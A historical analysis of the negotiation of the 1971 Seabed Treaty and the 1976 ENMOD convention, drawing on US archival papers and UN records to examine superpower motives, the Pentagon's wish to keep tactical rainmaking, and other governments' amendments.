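Without the seabed treaty to discuss, the Geneva committee would probably have spent more time on a test ban and still not have got one. Some delegates nevertheless thought it was avoiding its main job. The United Nations record of a First Committee meeting in November 1969 includes a complaint that the Geneva committee had given a major part of its session to the seabed while "ignoring or barely touching upon" measures of nuclear disarmament. The American papers contain nothing to support the charge that Washington and Moscow colluded to use the treaty as a distraction.

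For the United States, the cut-off, the other measure that the critics preferred, would have been rather like the seabed ban, because it would have restricted little that the country was still doing. According to the papers, by early 1969 the United States had already stopped producing enriched uranium for weapons, and had stopped nearly all its plutonium production for weapons. Some officials expected a cut-off to impress nobody, because other countries would assume that both superpowers already had more than enough material. It would have restricted the Soviet Union much more, since the Soviets were still producing the material, and Moscow consistently opposed it.

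### What the other governments asked for

The joint draft reached the committee late in its 1969 session, when the General Assembly was already meeting in New York. Most delegates welcomed it, but most of them also criticized it.

Sweden's delegate, Edelstam, reminded the committee on 16 October that the vast majority of members had wanted to demilitarise the seabed completely. He supported the smaller agreement but warned, a year before the treaty was finished, that people might interpret a partial treaty as "legitimizing" whatever it did not expressly forbid. India's delegate, whose country had asked for a ban on all weapons and on military bases that could threaten a coastal state, found the joint draft "greatly limited". Brazil's delegate, Frazão, wondered whether the text came from a purely bilateral bargain, which would explain why smaller states' interests had received so little attention.

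American officials had foreseen some of this. In March, they had written that unfriendly governments might take the omission of conventional weapons as a sign that the United States meant to go ahead with them. But one weakness of the permission claim is that the United States had argued since 1968 that military activity on the seabed was lawful unless a treaty prohibited it, so it did not need the Seabed Treaty to legitimize its listening devices.

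Some other governments did not want a wider ban either. Italy accepted the twelve-mile limit for weapons of mass destruction but said it would have to reconsider if a later agreement covered other weapons, and the Netherlands agreed. Pakistan wanted to exempt purely defensive installations. Some of the loudest calls for complete demilitarisation came from Soviet allies, who were supporting a position the Soviet Union had just given up. Dugersuren, the delegate of landlocked Mongolia, regretted that the plan had "boiled down" to arms control but praised Soviet flexibility in reaching the deal.

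The most detailed objections concerned verification. Canada's George Ignatieff said on 9 October that the "right to verify" could mean several things, some of them "not very reassuring". Under his working paper, a suspicious state would first observe, then consult the state responsible, then give notice of an inspection that would not interfere with the installation. If it still got no cooperation, it could go to the Security Council. Canada wanted access to the installation as a last resort, help through the UN Secretary-General for countries without the necessary equipment, and advance notice to any coastal state whose continental shelf was involved.

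In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Fifth Meeting* (1969), Argentina's Ortiz de Rozas divided the treaty's future parties into a few great powers, which could both place the weapons and check on each other, and everyone else. He called the equal right to verify "illusory" for the second group, because countries without submersibles would depend on the goodwill of someone who had them. At the same meeting, Pakistan's delegate said that the verification procedure was secure for the superpowers and of very limited value to most other countries.

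Poland and the Netherlands found a mistake in the draft, which banned nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond twelve miles from shore but did not say who could place them closer in. Many countries claimed only three miles of territorial water, so a foreign power could have argued that the treaty let it put nuclear weapons between three and twelve miles off their coasts.

Myrdal returned to the committee in February 1970 and proposed that the American and Soviet delegates meet informally with every delegation that had submitted an amendment and produce a text acceptable to all of them. The committee could use its formal meetings for other subjects in the meantime.

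The superpowers did make changes, in several stages:

| Objection | What the superpowers did |
|---|---|
| A foreign power might place weapons within twelve miles of another country's coast | They limited the exemption to the coastal state and its territorial waters |
| The "right to verify" was too vague | They added consultation, notice to other states in the region, inspection by agreement and recourse to the Security Council |
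| Small countries could not verify alone | They allowed help from other parties and, in the final text, through "appropriate international procedures" |
| The nuclear powers could veto amendments | They removed the veto |
| The draft had no provision for review | They added a review conference after five years |
| The promise of further negotiations was only in the preamble | They refused in April 1970, then added Article V |
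| The ban should cover conventional weapons and other military uses | They made no change |
| Inspectors should have access to installations | They made no change |

Leonard said in April 1970 that the revised draft included everything in Canada's latest paper except international procedures and a role for the Secretary-General. Nigeria's delegate had pointed out two weeks earlier that this paper was weaker than Canada's original. The superpowers gave way on almost every point that did not hurt them militarily, but they refused concessions that would have exposed American equipment or restricted conventional forces.

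The General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru against and Ecuador and France abstaining. The three Latin American countries claimed waters extending 200 miles from shore, so they probably objected to the twelve-mile line rather than to the weakness of the ban. None of the critics in Geneva voted against the treaty, which suggests they thought a weak treaty was better than none. It opened for signature in February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972.

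### The promise in Article V

Edelstam of Sweden proposed the original version of what became Article V in October 1969, after consulting other delegations. He borrowed some of the wording from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament negotiations. His text committed the parties to negotiate in good faith on "a more comprehensive prohibition of the use for military purposes" of the seabed. India, Pakistan and Argentina also wanted a binding promise in the body of the treaty, as did Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Mongolia. With so many Soviet allies in favour, the main resistance probably came from Washington. Leonard told the committee in April 1970 that the preamble went far enough.

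The superpowers gave in before the Assembly voted, but they changed the wording. Article V commits the parties to negotiate on measures "for the prevention of an arms race" on the seabed. Edelstam had warned against the phrase "arms race", because diplomats often used it to mean competition to add weapons, or even only to add new types. A state could accept the final wording and still argue that its existing sonar and mines had nothing to do with an arms race.

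At the first review conference, in June 1977, the American delegate, Sloss, used the wording in much the way Edelstam had feared. He argued that further negotiations under Article V were "not justified at the present time" because an arms race on the seabed was unlikely. Sweden's original text would have made this argument harder, because military use of the seabed plainly continued whether or not there was an arms race.

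Romania's delegate complained that the parties had not kept their promise, since there had been no seabed negotiations in five years. The Dutch delegate was disappointed that nobody had given the conference information about new technology, which it was supposed to take into account, and found it hard to believe that there was nothing to report. But by 1977 the superpowers were not the only countries resisting a wider treaty. Canada had drawn up a list of conventional seabed weapons during the 1969 negotiations, but its delegate now thought that wider demilitarisation was no more feasible or desirable than before. Japan also considered a total ban unrealistic and mentioned anti-submarine sonar as an example of a defensive use.

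The conference nevertheless asked the Geneva committee to "proceed promptly" with considering further measures. No second seabed treaty followed, and Article V was still unfulfilled when the parties met again in 1983 and 1989. Sweden was still trying to influence the outcome in 1989, when it submitted its *Proposal of Sweden for inclusion in the final declaration* (United Nations, 1989).

The delegates had no violations to discuss. In the 1960s people had feared that nuclear missiles would be placed on the ocean floor, and in 1977 Britain's Mr Ashe credited the treaty with preventing this. His claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the American papers show that Washington had no plan to put missiles there. It is more plausible if he meant that, without the treaty, fear of the other might later have led either side to start such a programme.

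The superpowers later closed one gap in the Seabed Treaty through bilateral agreements. Article IX of the SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, would have banned seabed launchers for ballistic and cruise missiles, and an agreed statement extended the ban to the coastal zone that the Seabed Treaty exempts. The United States never ratified SALT II, but the 1991 START treaty contained a similar ban. In the March 1969 papers, one argument for a seabed treaty was that the exempt coastal strip would still leave the United States many thousands of square miles for such weapons if it ever needed them. A decade later the American government was willing to give up that option.

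### Did the weapon stay unwanted?

START expired in December 2009. Since the 2010s, Russian and Western press reports have described a Russian project called Skif, a ballistic missile that would wait in a container on the seabed until it received a signal to launch. Public evidence about the project is thin and does not establish that Russia has deployed such a missile.

If the reports are right, someone in the Russian military eventually saw a use for the kind of weapon that American planners in 1969 thought was not worth its cost. A missile on the seabed is hard to find and doesn't need a submarine to carry it around for months. But the project would not show that Soviet officers wanted one when their diplomats negotiated the treaty, because missiles, submarines and American defences changed over the forty years in between.

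Deploying Skif would not necessarily violate the Seabed Treaty either. Russia could legally place the missile within twelve miles of its own coast, where its navy could also guard it most easily. The treaty would forbid placing it farther out, so the ban may now constrain Russia there.

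## Why did Washington want a threshold on environmental warfare?

Environmental warfare means using the weather, the climate, the oceans or the earth as a weapon. The United States had never built the weapon that the Seabed Treaty concerned, but its armed forces had practised one kind of environmental warfare for years by the time American officials planned a treaty on it in 1974. The officials proposed to ban the other kinds.

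### Rainmaking over Southeast Asia

From 1966 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads and paths North Vietnam used to move troops and supplies south. Crews released particles such as silver iodide, which help moisture in clouds condense and fall as rain. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* dates the first tests to October 1966. Lethbridge News Now, a Canadian local news site, counts 2,602 flights and 47,409 seeding cartridges from 1967 to 1972.

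Rain already made the roads hard to use at the height of the wet season. Planners hoped to increase the rainfall and extend the season to soften road surfaces, cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

Nobody could show how well the cloud seeding worked. In a secret briefing in 1974, Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster told two senators that monitoring of enemy traffic had "verified beyond any doubt the naturally adverse effects of rainfall". But this showed only that rain hindered traffic. To measure the effect of the seeding, someone would have had to know how much rain would have fallen without it. Guhin, a member of the National Security Council staff, wrote in his August 1974 summary, *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, that the programme had apparently had some effect on primitive roads, but he called its results "limited and unquantifiable".

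The journalist Seymour Hersh described the campaign in the *New York Times* in July 1972. A year later the Senate voted 82 to 10 for a resolution by Senator Claiborne Pell urging the government to seek a treaty against any use of environmental or geophysical modification as a weapon of war. Pell also wanted the treaty to forbid research for that purpose. The resolution was advisory, and the Nixon administration, which had put off a decision on military weather modification in 1972, did not act on it at once. Pell held hearings in January 1974. That month Kissinger asked the Pentagon what it could actually do.

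The US military could do very little to modify the environment. The Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity* listed two operational programmes, both for clearing fog. The army used helicopters, and the air force used dry ice and propane. The Pentagon could not alter the oceans, the earth's interior or the upper atmosphere in any controlled way that would help it fight, and even its knowledge of rain and fog was "minimal". Guhin called weather modification a "weapon of opportunity" because a commander needed the right clouds over the right place when rain would help him.

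### The three options

In the spring of 1974, Soviet diplomats suggested using the coming Moscow summit to announce talks on banning environmental warfare. Kissinger, in *International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, ordered a study of possible limits by 13 May. He also asked for ways to narrow the discussion to techniques that would be practical within the decade. The government eventually chose nearly the opposite, an option that banned mainly impractical techniques and still allowed practical ones.

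| Option | What the United States would accept | Hostile uses left open | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No international limits | All | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| 2 | A ban on military uses with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects" | Local, tactical changes to rain and fog | Office of the Secretary of Defense; acceptable to the Joint Chiefs |
| 3 | A ban on all hostile uses | None of the techniques under study | State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |

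No agency wanted to limit research or purely protective uses, such as weakening a storm that threatened American forces or clearing fog for a rescue mission.

Option 2, the threshold, would have banned any military use of climate modification, significant changes to the oceans, and attempts to set off earthquakes or tidal waves. It would also have banned steering or strengthening hurricanes and making "continuous and extended" changes to rainfall. The administration had already said publicly that it would not use climate modification for hostile purposes if anyone ever developed it, so that part of the ban would have required no new concession.

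These papers consistently treat the rainmaking in Southeast Asia as something Option 2 would allow, even though the wording about rainfall could be read to cover a campaign of 2,602 flights. Officials evidently judged the rainmaking by the local and temporary effects of each operation rather than by the length of the whole campaign. Guhin listed this kind of difficulty among the option's disadvantages, because it would often be unclear whether a particular action was permitted.

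The Joint Chiefs preferred no limits, as they had on the seabed. They could accept Option 2 because it would do "no serious damage to our military posture", as Kissinger reported to Nixon that summer in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*. They opposed Option 3, arguing that the United States would be giving up its techniques without knowing what the Soviet Union was giving up, and might regret it after a technological breakthrough.

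The State Department and the arms control agency argued that a ban on all hostile use would be clearer and match what most people understood by "environmental warfare". They also doubted that other governments would accept a narrower ban.

All three options left out changes to the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, which the study set aside for further examination. The Pentagon thought that altering it could one day disrupt an enemy's radio and its detection of missile launches, and this was among the few techniques that officials expected to matter militarily. The surviving summary does not explain the omission, so it is at most weak evidence that officials wanted to protect a useful technique. The finished treaty did not exempt the ionosphere.

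### A search for a neutral word

Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed environmental warfare at the Moscow summit, at the end of a long session on limiting underground nuclear tests. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko complained that the American text was "more a permission than a prohibition". Kissinger conceded that the comment was not unreasonable. He said he was looking for a neutral word that would let the Soviets claim to favour a ban without committing the Americans to one.

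Gromyko and Kissinger considered the words "restrain", "control", "limit" and "curb". Gromyko objected that a limit could let a country multiply its missiles by ten, and that restraining a military use meant going ahead with it in small doses. Kissinger replied that the United States could not yet support a ban, although he expected the negotiations to move toward one. He wanted the text to refer to removing the dangers of environmental modification rather than eliminating its use.

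The joint statement of 3 July followed his approach. The two governments promised to advocate the most effective measures possible "to overcome the dangers" of military use. The preamble said that such use could have "widespread, long-lasting, and severe effects", wording very close to the later treaty's. The threshold was probably an American idea, since Option 2 came from a report of 10 May, seven weeks before the summit. The State Department's editors could not find the report itself, so the published papers don't show who first wrote the phrase. The Office of the Secretary of Defense was the agency that argued for the threshold.

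The American plan used the three adjectives, which had described a danger in the summit statement, to set the limits of the ban. It also changed "and" to "or", which made the proposed ban wider than the summit wording implied, because an attack would need only one of the three effects to be illegal.

### "The only things we know how to do"

Kissinger sent Nixon his recommendation between the summit and Nixon's resignation on 9 August. Although he was secretary of state as well as national security adviser, he backed the Pentagon's option over the one the State Department wanted. He warned that critics might say the United States was leaving out of the talks "the only things we know how to do and have done", but he thought this problem "should prove manageable".

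This closely matches what the critics in Geneva charged. Guhin repeated the warning in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, the memorandum that briefed Kissinger for a meeting of senior officials on 28 August.

The State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* show Kissinger trying to find out what Option 2 would ban. Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department mentioned earthquakes and tidal waves, and said the United States lacked the technology for most items on the list. Robert Ingersoll of the State Department insisted the United States could create earthquakes. Kissinger doubted it, recalling a nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands that people had expected to set one off. Robert Miller of the arms control agency added that the method would work only if the enemy moved onto the fault first. When Kissinger asked whether they were discussing things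 the country could not currently do, Ingersoll agreed, except for earthquakes.

By the end, Kissinger thought the practical differences between the Pentagon's ban and the wider one were "really quite negligible". Both would permit research, and nobody was likely to use these techniques in peacetime. In a major war, he said, both superpowers would have to reassess their positions anyway. If he meant that they might abandon the treaty, he expected neither version to give much protection.

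He also explained why he wanted to talk to the Soviets alone. The bilateral negotiations were "being used as a device to block discussion of this issue at the UN", where he hoped to send the subject to a study group. This is direct evidence that the Americans used private talks to keep other governments from taking up a question. It is poor evidence of collusion, though, because the Soviets were trying to put the question on the UN's agenda at the time.

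In a revised memorandum to President Ford, Kissinger was blunter about the main drawback of the Pentagon's option: it would ban only techniques that were theoretically possible and would have limited military value even if developed. Ford initialled his approval. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* (1974), dated 15 October, made Option 2 the basis for talks with Moscow.

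These papers support the empty-ban claim even more strongly than the American papers on the seabed do. The United States had declined to build a seabed weapon that its engineers might have managed, but its officials agreed that most of the forbidden environmental weapons did not exist. The ban could still matter if someone later learned to make them. Guhin listed the prevention of "possible arms competition" among the advantages of the threshold, and the Pentagon wanted research to continue partly to guard against a technological surprise.

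### Was verification the real reason?

Kissinger and Guhin both thought the military case for keeping tactical rainmaking was not very strong, but they recommended keeping it on the grounds that a ban would be hard to verify. An outside observer might notice an attempt to change an ocean current, whereas a few aircraft could seed clouds without anyone knowing.

If that were the whole explanation, the carve-out claim would be weak. The argument had some merit, since American crews had seeded clouds for years before the public learned of it.

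But the argument fits some of the exempt activities better than others. Guhin wrote in his own summary that the chance of detecting scattered events would be low "except for fog modification", and that repeated or large-scale seeding would be easier to spot. Kissinger nevertheless told Ford that tactical changes to both fog and rain might escape detection. Guhin also admitted that nobody had studied verification extensively, so officials were relying rather heavily on a distinction they had not examined closely.

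The other motive is also explicit in the papers. According to Guhin, the fundamental difference between the agencies was that the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs "wish to retain the right" to use rain and fog for hostile purposes. For the Pentagon, the threshold was a way to exempt these uses, while Kissinger seems to have accepted it because it was easier to verify and kept the Joint Chiefs' support. By Kissinger's estimate, tactical rainmaking was worth far less than the small-scale activity that power A insists on keeping in the model of two rivals, and the United States could probably have given it up with little loss.

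In September, an interagency group wrote a script for the talks, the State Department's *Illustrative Scenarios for Bilateral U.S.-Soviet Talks on Environmental Warfare*. The group expected the Soviets to bring up rainmaking and suggested replying that its effects were "transient" and that the aircraft could go undetected. The arms control agency added several dissents in footnotes. It feared that detailed talk of hypothetical weapons could "stimulate military interest where there is none today". It also warned that other governments might see long superpower talks as a diversion from more important arms control problems. The agency thus anticipated the charge that the talks displaced more important work, but its warning about how they would look does not show that anyone intended a diversion.

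Kissinger told both presidents that starting with the threshold would not prevent a wider ban later if the Soviets raised one. He expected the United States would have to face the question once other countries joined the negotiations, and this didn't trouble him. The Soviets had already raised a wider ban before Ford's decision went out, but the Americans stayed with the threshold, and it was in the identical drafts that the two governments submitted in August 1975.

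### The Soviet draft of September 1974

On 24 September, without waiting for the private talks, the Soviet delegation at the UN introduced a draft resolution and a draft convention against manipulating nature or the climate for military purposes, or for any other purpose that would harm international security or people's health and welfare. It wanted the General Assembly to send the draft convention to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The draft had no threshold like the Pentagon's.

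In *Environmental Warfare*, Elliott and Sonnenfeldt gave Kissinger four objections to the Soviet proposal: it was broader than the Americans had envisaged, it might restrict civil projects, it took the subject to a large forum before the two governments had explored it together, and it assumed that the answer had to be an international convention. The last two objections concerned who would control the negotiation, not the merits of the ban. Kissinger decided to ask the Soviets directly to postpone their initiative, and to have American diplomats work on the resolution in the meantime.

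The two delegations met in Moscow from 1 to 5 November. The State Department's *Telegram 178* (1975), which contains Washington's account to its NATO allies, describes the Soviets repeatedly pressing the Americans to accept the Soviet draft or write their own. The Soviets wanted a detailed list of forbidden activities and a ban on research and development as well. They answered one American objection by explaining that their text covered every hostile use, even without a declared war, but not the incidental effects of civil projects. The Americans rejected the draft as a basis for discussion and proposed the threshold. They opposed the research ban because the same work could serve civil or military purposes and nobody could verify which.

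There is some reason to think the Soviets meant it. Gromyko had argued for a real prohibition in a closed meeting at the summit, with no audience to impress, and his diplomats did so again in November. The proposal also suited Soviet interests. American analysts thought the Soviet weather programme was about as large as their own but weaker in instruments and computing, which would have given Moscow a sincere reason to want a ban.

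But the broad Soviet draft was also good propaganda. It embarrassed the United States over Vietnam, and it resembled what the American Senate had asked for, including the ban on research. A research ban would probably have restrained American laboratories more than Soviet ones, because Congress and the press could expose a secret American programme. Moscow had also made a sweeping proposal for the seabed in 1969, then settled within months for something close to the American scope. It did much the same with environmental warfare in less than a year.

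That retreat doesn't prove the draft was insincere. The Soviets may have preferred a full ban and still thought a partial one better than nothing, as power B does in the model. Washington never tested their sincerity by accepting a ban on all hostile use, although two of its own agencies recommended accepting one.

Officials in Washington were also guessing at Soviet motives. In August, Kissinger offered his colleagues three explanations: the Soviets wanted something to sign at the summit, they were behind and hoped to learn what the Americans were doing, or they had discovered something and wanted to stop the Americans from following. He thought one of the first two was more likely, but called this a gut feeling. He had reported in April that the Soviets remained "most eager for a successful summit" (Kissinger, 1974, *Cable to Brent Scowcroft from Secretary Kissinger*), which fits the first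 explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

Only Soviet records could show whether the general staff approved the draft or assumed the Americans would reject it. American analysts had fairly good evidence of a secret Soviet military programme, particularly for dispersing fog and cloud in the Arctic, but did not know how far it went. The American papers are consistent with two explanations of why Moscow accepted the American threshold. If Soviet officers had offensive techniques they wanted to keep, they may have welcomed it, and the carve-out would have served both drafters. Moscow probably accepted it to get a treaty if they had no such techniques.

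## What did other governments change in the environmental warfare treaty?

On 21 August 1975, the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts in Geneva. The drafts banned "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification techniques, but only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and only when one party to the treaty used them to harm another. Article II defined the techniques and gave examples, including earthquakes and changes to the ozone layer. A government that suspected a violation could consult the other side and then complain to the UN Security Council.

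The identical drafts omitted two things that the Soviet Union had proposed a year earlier, a ban on preparing to use such techniques and a provision for review conferences. According to the United Nations report on the 1976 session, East Germany and Poland preferred the earlier Soviet text in some respects but supported the drafts anyway. Hungary warned that demands for "exaggerated precision" would only cause delay. Argentina replied that the General Assembly had given other members' suggestions the same standing as the drafts, and had asked for agreement in 1976 only if possible.

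The committee heard from experts in April, and its working group met 29 times between 2 July and 1 September. The lawyer Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, says the work went quickly because the superpowers agreed on the treaty's purpose and had the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as a model. They reused much of its structure, including a complaints procedure that Sweden already disliked.

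### Mexico's attack on the threshold

Mexico made its main speech against the threshold clause at the end of August 1976, about a week before the committee finished. The speaker was almost certainly García Robles, who gave Mexico's reasons on 26 August, though the committee's report attributes the speech only to the Mexican delegation.

García Robles argued that the ban in Article I was legally equivalent to declaring that each party "shall be entitled to use environmental modification techniques for military or other hostile purposes", provided the effects were not widespread, long-lasting or severe. He was alarmed that the treaty could legitimise such "monstrous" techniques. He also expected it to set a precedent for international law, because the committee was legislating on a completely new subject. In the working group, Mexico warned that the article "might legitimize many acts of environmental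 warfare" and asked for the threshold for effects to be removed.

This is the plainest form of the permission claim, though the rewording isn't quite equivalent to the original. Promising not to burn down a neighbour's house doesn't give someone the right to burn the shed, because other rules may forbid that. Mexico's argument about precedent was stronger. As Vöneky points out, no specific treaty prohibited rainmaking or other environmental warfare before this one, so governments had few other rules to rely on.

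Argentina had said earlier in the session that the clause could legitimise techniques below the threshold. Pakistan could not understand why the sponsors, having already exempted peaceful uses, also wanted to permit some hostile ones. The Netherlands, a NATO member, and Iran, then an American ally, both thought a total ban preferable on balance.

The Americans defended the threshold as a way to avoid quarrels over trivial incidents and accusations that nobody could prove. They did not mention that the Pentagon wanted to keep tactical rainmaking. The Soviet delegation said the clause came from harmonising the two governments' views and covered the effects that posed the main danger. India, which had criticised the seabed draft as too limited, supported the threshold for much the same reason as the Americans.

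Argentina had a good answer to the point about trivial incidents: the Biological Weapons Convention had no threshold, even though violations were hard to verify, and governments could settle small complaints by consulting each other. Article I also already applied only to techniques used "as the means of destruction, damage or injury".

The Americans read those words as exempting any use that did not itself harm another party. Clearing fog from an airfield harms nobody directly, so the Pentagon could probably have kept that technique under a ban without a threshold, and it needed the threshold mainly for rainmaking.

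On 3 September the American delegation added that the threshold was low enough to discourage hostile uses with effects anywhere near it. This is plausible for a technique with unpredictable effects, such as steering a hurricane, because a commander could not be sure of staying below the threshold, but it is less convincing for seeding a few clouds.

As a compromise, Romania suggested keeping the threshold for the time being. The parties would promise to negotiate on the smaller techniques it left out, and could also promise not to use them during the talks. The sponsors put neither promise in the treaty. Romania then announced that it would interpret the article on review conferences as a commitment to negotiate on those techniques.

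### Earthquakes, rivers and herbicides

West Germany objected that several examples in Article II, including tsunamis, changes in ocean currents and perhaps earthquakes, were not feasible. It wanted the list to include diverting rivers, which armies could do. Sweden thought the list would draw attention to methods that would never matter and away from serious developments elsewhere. Thorsson had already objected to it at the General Assembly in November 1975. Argentina suggested adding some less sophisticated examples.

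Pakistan had a different objection. It wanted an annex listing as many techniques as possible, including apparently peaceful ones that a government could turn to hostile use.

The Americans conceded that some of the techniques were only theoretically possible, but said it was important to ban them before anyone perfected them. This is the usual argument for a non-armament measure, and a reasonable one. The concession also gave critics reason to suspect, without seeing any secret papers, that the treaty banned very little anyone could do. Kissinger had told two presidents much the same in private.

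The sponsors moved the examples out of Article II and into one of the Understandings, the agreed interpretations that the committee recorded in its report. The Soviet delegation had been willing to put them in an annex, but the members could not agree on what legal status an annex would have. Earthquakes, tsunamis and ocean currents stayed on the list. Rivers, which West Germany had wanted to include, were not added, but Pakistan stated for the record that it understood "ecological balance", one of the listed items, to include a region's water.

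A Dutch suggestion may have mattered more than the change of place. The Netherlands had complained that the draft did not make clear whether every example on the list would exceed the threshold. The Understanding now provided that all the listed phenomena, if caused for hostile purposes, would have widespread, long-lasting or severe results, or could reasonably be expected to. Hostile use of environmental modification to cause any of them "would be prohibited".

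Britain asked whether the treaty covered herbicides. In April 1976 the American delegate, Joseph Martin, said it did if a country used them to harm another party and the effects exceeded the threshold. He added that using such techniques to upset a region's ecological balance would also be illegal.

His answer counts against the claim that the ban was empty, since American forces had sprayed herbicides over large areas of South Vietnam. But it was only one delegation's statement, and none of the four Understandings mentions herbicides by name.

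### What the three words meant

Several governments would accept the threshold only if it was defined. On 20 April 1976 Martin gave the American interpretation of its three adjectives, and the committee later adopted a revised version as its Understanding on Article I. The relevant parts of Martin's speech, quoted in Jarose's legal study of the treaty, *A Sleeping Giant* (2024), show how the wording changed.

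| Word | American reading, April 1976 | Final Understanding, September 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread | An area of several hundred square kilometres, possibly as the combined result of a series of operations | An area "on the scale of several hundred square kilometres" |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or about a season | The same |
| Severe | A "very serious disruption" of the environment that causes "very serious damage or injury to persons or property" | "Serious or significant disruption or harm" affecting people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets |

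The definition of "severe" changed most. "Very serious" became "serious or significant", and the definition now explicitly covered natural resources. Both changes widened the ban by lowering its threshold.

The change to "widespread" may have had the opposite effect. Martin had explained that a series of operations over months or years could count together if their combined damage struck a large enough area at about the same time. The final text neither repeats nor contradicts this.

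Diplomats elsewhere in Geneva were negotiating a protocol on the laws of war that used nearly the same three adjectives, so the committee specified that its definitions applied only to ENMOD. According to Jarose, the protocol's negotiators took "long-term" to mean a decade or more. The protocol also requires damage to meet all three tests, whereas ENMOD requires only one.

To see how the definitions work, suppose country A wants to stop country B's supply trucks, and both countries are parties to the treaty. A seeds clouds over a valley of 50 square kilometres in B and produces heavy rain for two weeks.

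- **Widespread.** The valley is too small. It would take six valleys of this size to cover 300 square kilometres, which is about the least anyone could call "several hundred". On Martin's reading, A could not avoid the limit by treating the six as separate operations if the damage struck them all at about the same time.
- **Long-lasting.** Two weeks of rain is much shorter than a season, but the treaty limits the effects rather than the operation. If a landslide closed the valley's only road for three months, B could claim that the effects were long-lasting.
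- **Severe.** This depends on the harm. If floods drowned villagers or destroyed the harvest, A would have broken the treaty however small the valley. If the trucks merely got stuck and the road dried out within days, A would probably have been safe under the April definition. The final wording gives B a better argument, because a supply road is an asset and closing it for two weeks could be a "significant disruption".

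By these three tests, A could probably make the road muddy without breaking the treaty, as long as it did nothing worse. But the Understanding on Article II lists "changes in weather patterns", with clouds and precipitation as examples, and treats anything on the list as exceeding the threshold when a government causes it for hostile purposes. B could therefore argue that A's rain was illegal without proving any of the three effects.

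The Americans had made statements that help each side. Earlier in 1976 they had named rainmaking as a technique that might not be expected to cause effects above the threshold, which helps A. On 3 September they said that the treaty was "not permissive" about any of the listed phenomena, and that they would assume any hostile attempt to cause one was intended to exceed the threshold, which helps B. The two statements are compatible if a little extra rain in one valley is not a change in a weather *pattern*, as A's lawyers would surely argue.

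If B's interpretation is right, the other governments removed much of the exemption the Pentagon wanted, perhaps without the Americans intending it. The exemption survived if A's is right, and the text alone isn't enough to decide between the two.

The legal weight of the Understandings is also uncertain, since they are not part of the convention. Pakistan complained that their status was unclear. West Germany would have preferred them in the treaty itself. Brazil thought the definitions of the three words "definitely not satisfactory" and preferred to leave them in the committee's report. Jarose concludes that lawyers should probably treat the Understandings as an instrument related to the treaty, because governments wrote them to guide its interpretation and have often relied on them.

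### Outsiders, complaints and smaller requests

Article I protects only states that have joined the treaty. The Netherlands, Iran, Japan, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Mexico wanted the ban to protect every state. The Soviet delegation replied that states outside the treaty would then have no reason to join, since they would be protected but still free to use the techniques against its parties. Canada and India agreed.

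That is a fair argument about incentives, but the resulting gap is large. A party could flood a non-member's entire coast without violating Article I.

Both US allies and nonaligned governments criticized the complaints procedure. Under the identical drafts, a dissatisfied government could go to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto an investigation. Romania noted that the UN Charter already allowed governments to complain to the Council about hostile acts, so the procedure added little.

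Sweden wanted the Council to treat the opening of an investigation as a procedural decision, which no member could veto. The Netherlands proposed that the UN Secretary-General investigate first, with help from experts and a committee of parties. It pointed out that governments would hesitate to accuse anyone without conclusive evidence, which in this field they could hardly get without an investigation.

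The sponsors kept the veto but added a consultative committee of experts. The Secretary-General must convene the committee within a month if any party requests it. Any party may appoint an expert, and each expert may ask governments and international organisations for information. The committee then sends its findings of fact to all parties.

The committee cannot vote on matters of substance, and its summary must include every view presented to it. An accused government could appoint an expert and have its denial included. Italy doubted that the committee would have much practical effect on the Security Council's decisions. The committee could still embarrass a violator, because its summary would reach every party before a veto could block action.

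The sponsors' answers to other requests were mixed:

| Request | Among those asking | What the sponsors did |
|---|---|---|
| Aim to eliminate the danger rather than limit it | Argentina, Iran, Mongolia | Changed the preamble |
| Promote cooperation on peaceful uses | Argentina, Egypt, Yugoslavia | Added a paragraph to Article III |
| Hold review conferences | Netherlands, Canada, India, Bulgaria | Added them, with the first after five years |
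| Make the UN Secretary-General the treaty's depositary | Australia | Agreed |
| Ban threats to use the techniques | Sweden, Japan, Egypt, Pakistan | Refused, arguing that the ban on use was enough |
| Ban preparation or military research | Netherlands, Hungary, Argentina | Refused |
| Cover uses "expected" to have the effects | Netherlands, Sweden, Japan | Kept "having", though the Americans said they would count expected effects |
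| Make states liable for damage from peaceful uses | Italy, Egypt | Refused |

In the new preamble, the parties express a wish to "prohibit effectively" all hostile use, without any threshold. Two years earlier, Kissinger had spent part of a summit meeting trying to avoid committing the United States to a prohibition. But the preamble creates no duty, and the threshold stayed in Article I. The article on review conferences is more useful to the critics because it requires the first conference to examine how well the main ban was working.

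As with the seabed treaty, the superpowers conceded more on procedure than on what this treaty banned. Their main concessions on the ban itself were the definition of "severe" and the Understanding on Article II.

### The votes in New York

Mexico kept pressing its case after the committee sent the text to the General Assembly. On 2 September it had given the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976) a working paper on the scope of the ban, and it sent a paper on the same subject to New York with the *Letter dated 15 November 1976 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* (United Nations, 1976).

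Romania also objected in the First Committee. According to the United Nations record, its delegate said that the lack of a comprehensive ban had kept Romania and other states from consenting to the text in Geneva. The delegate quoted García Robles as saying that the Geneva delegations "failed this year to agree" on a convention.

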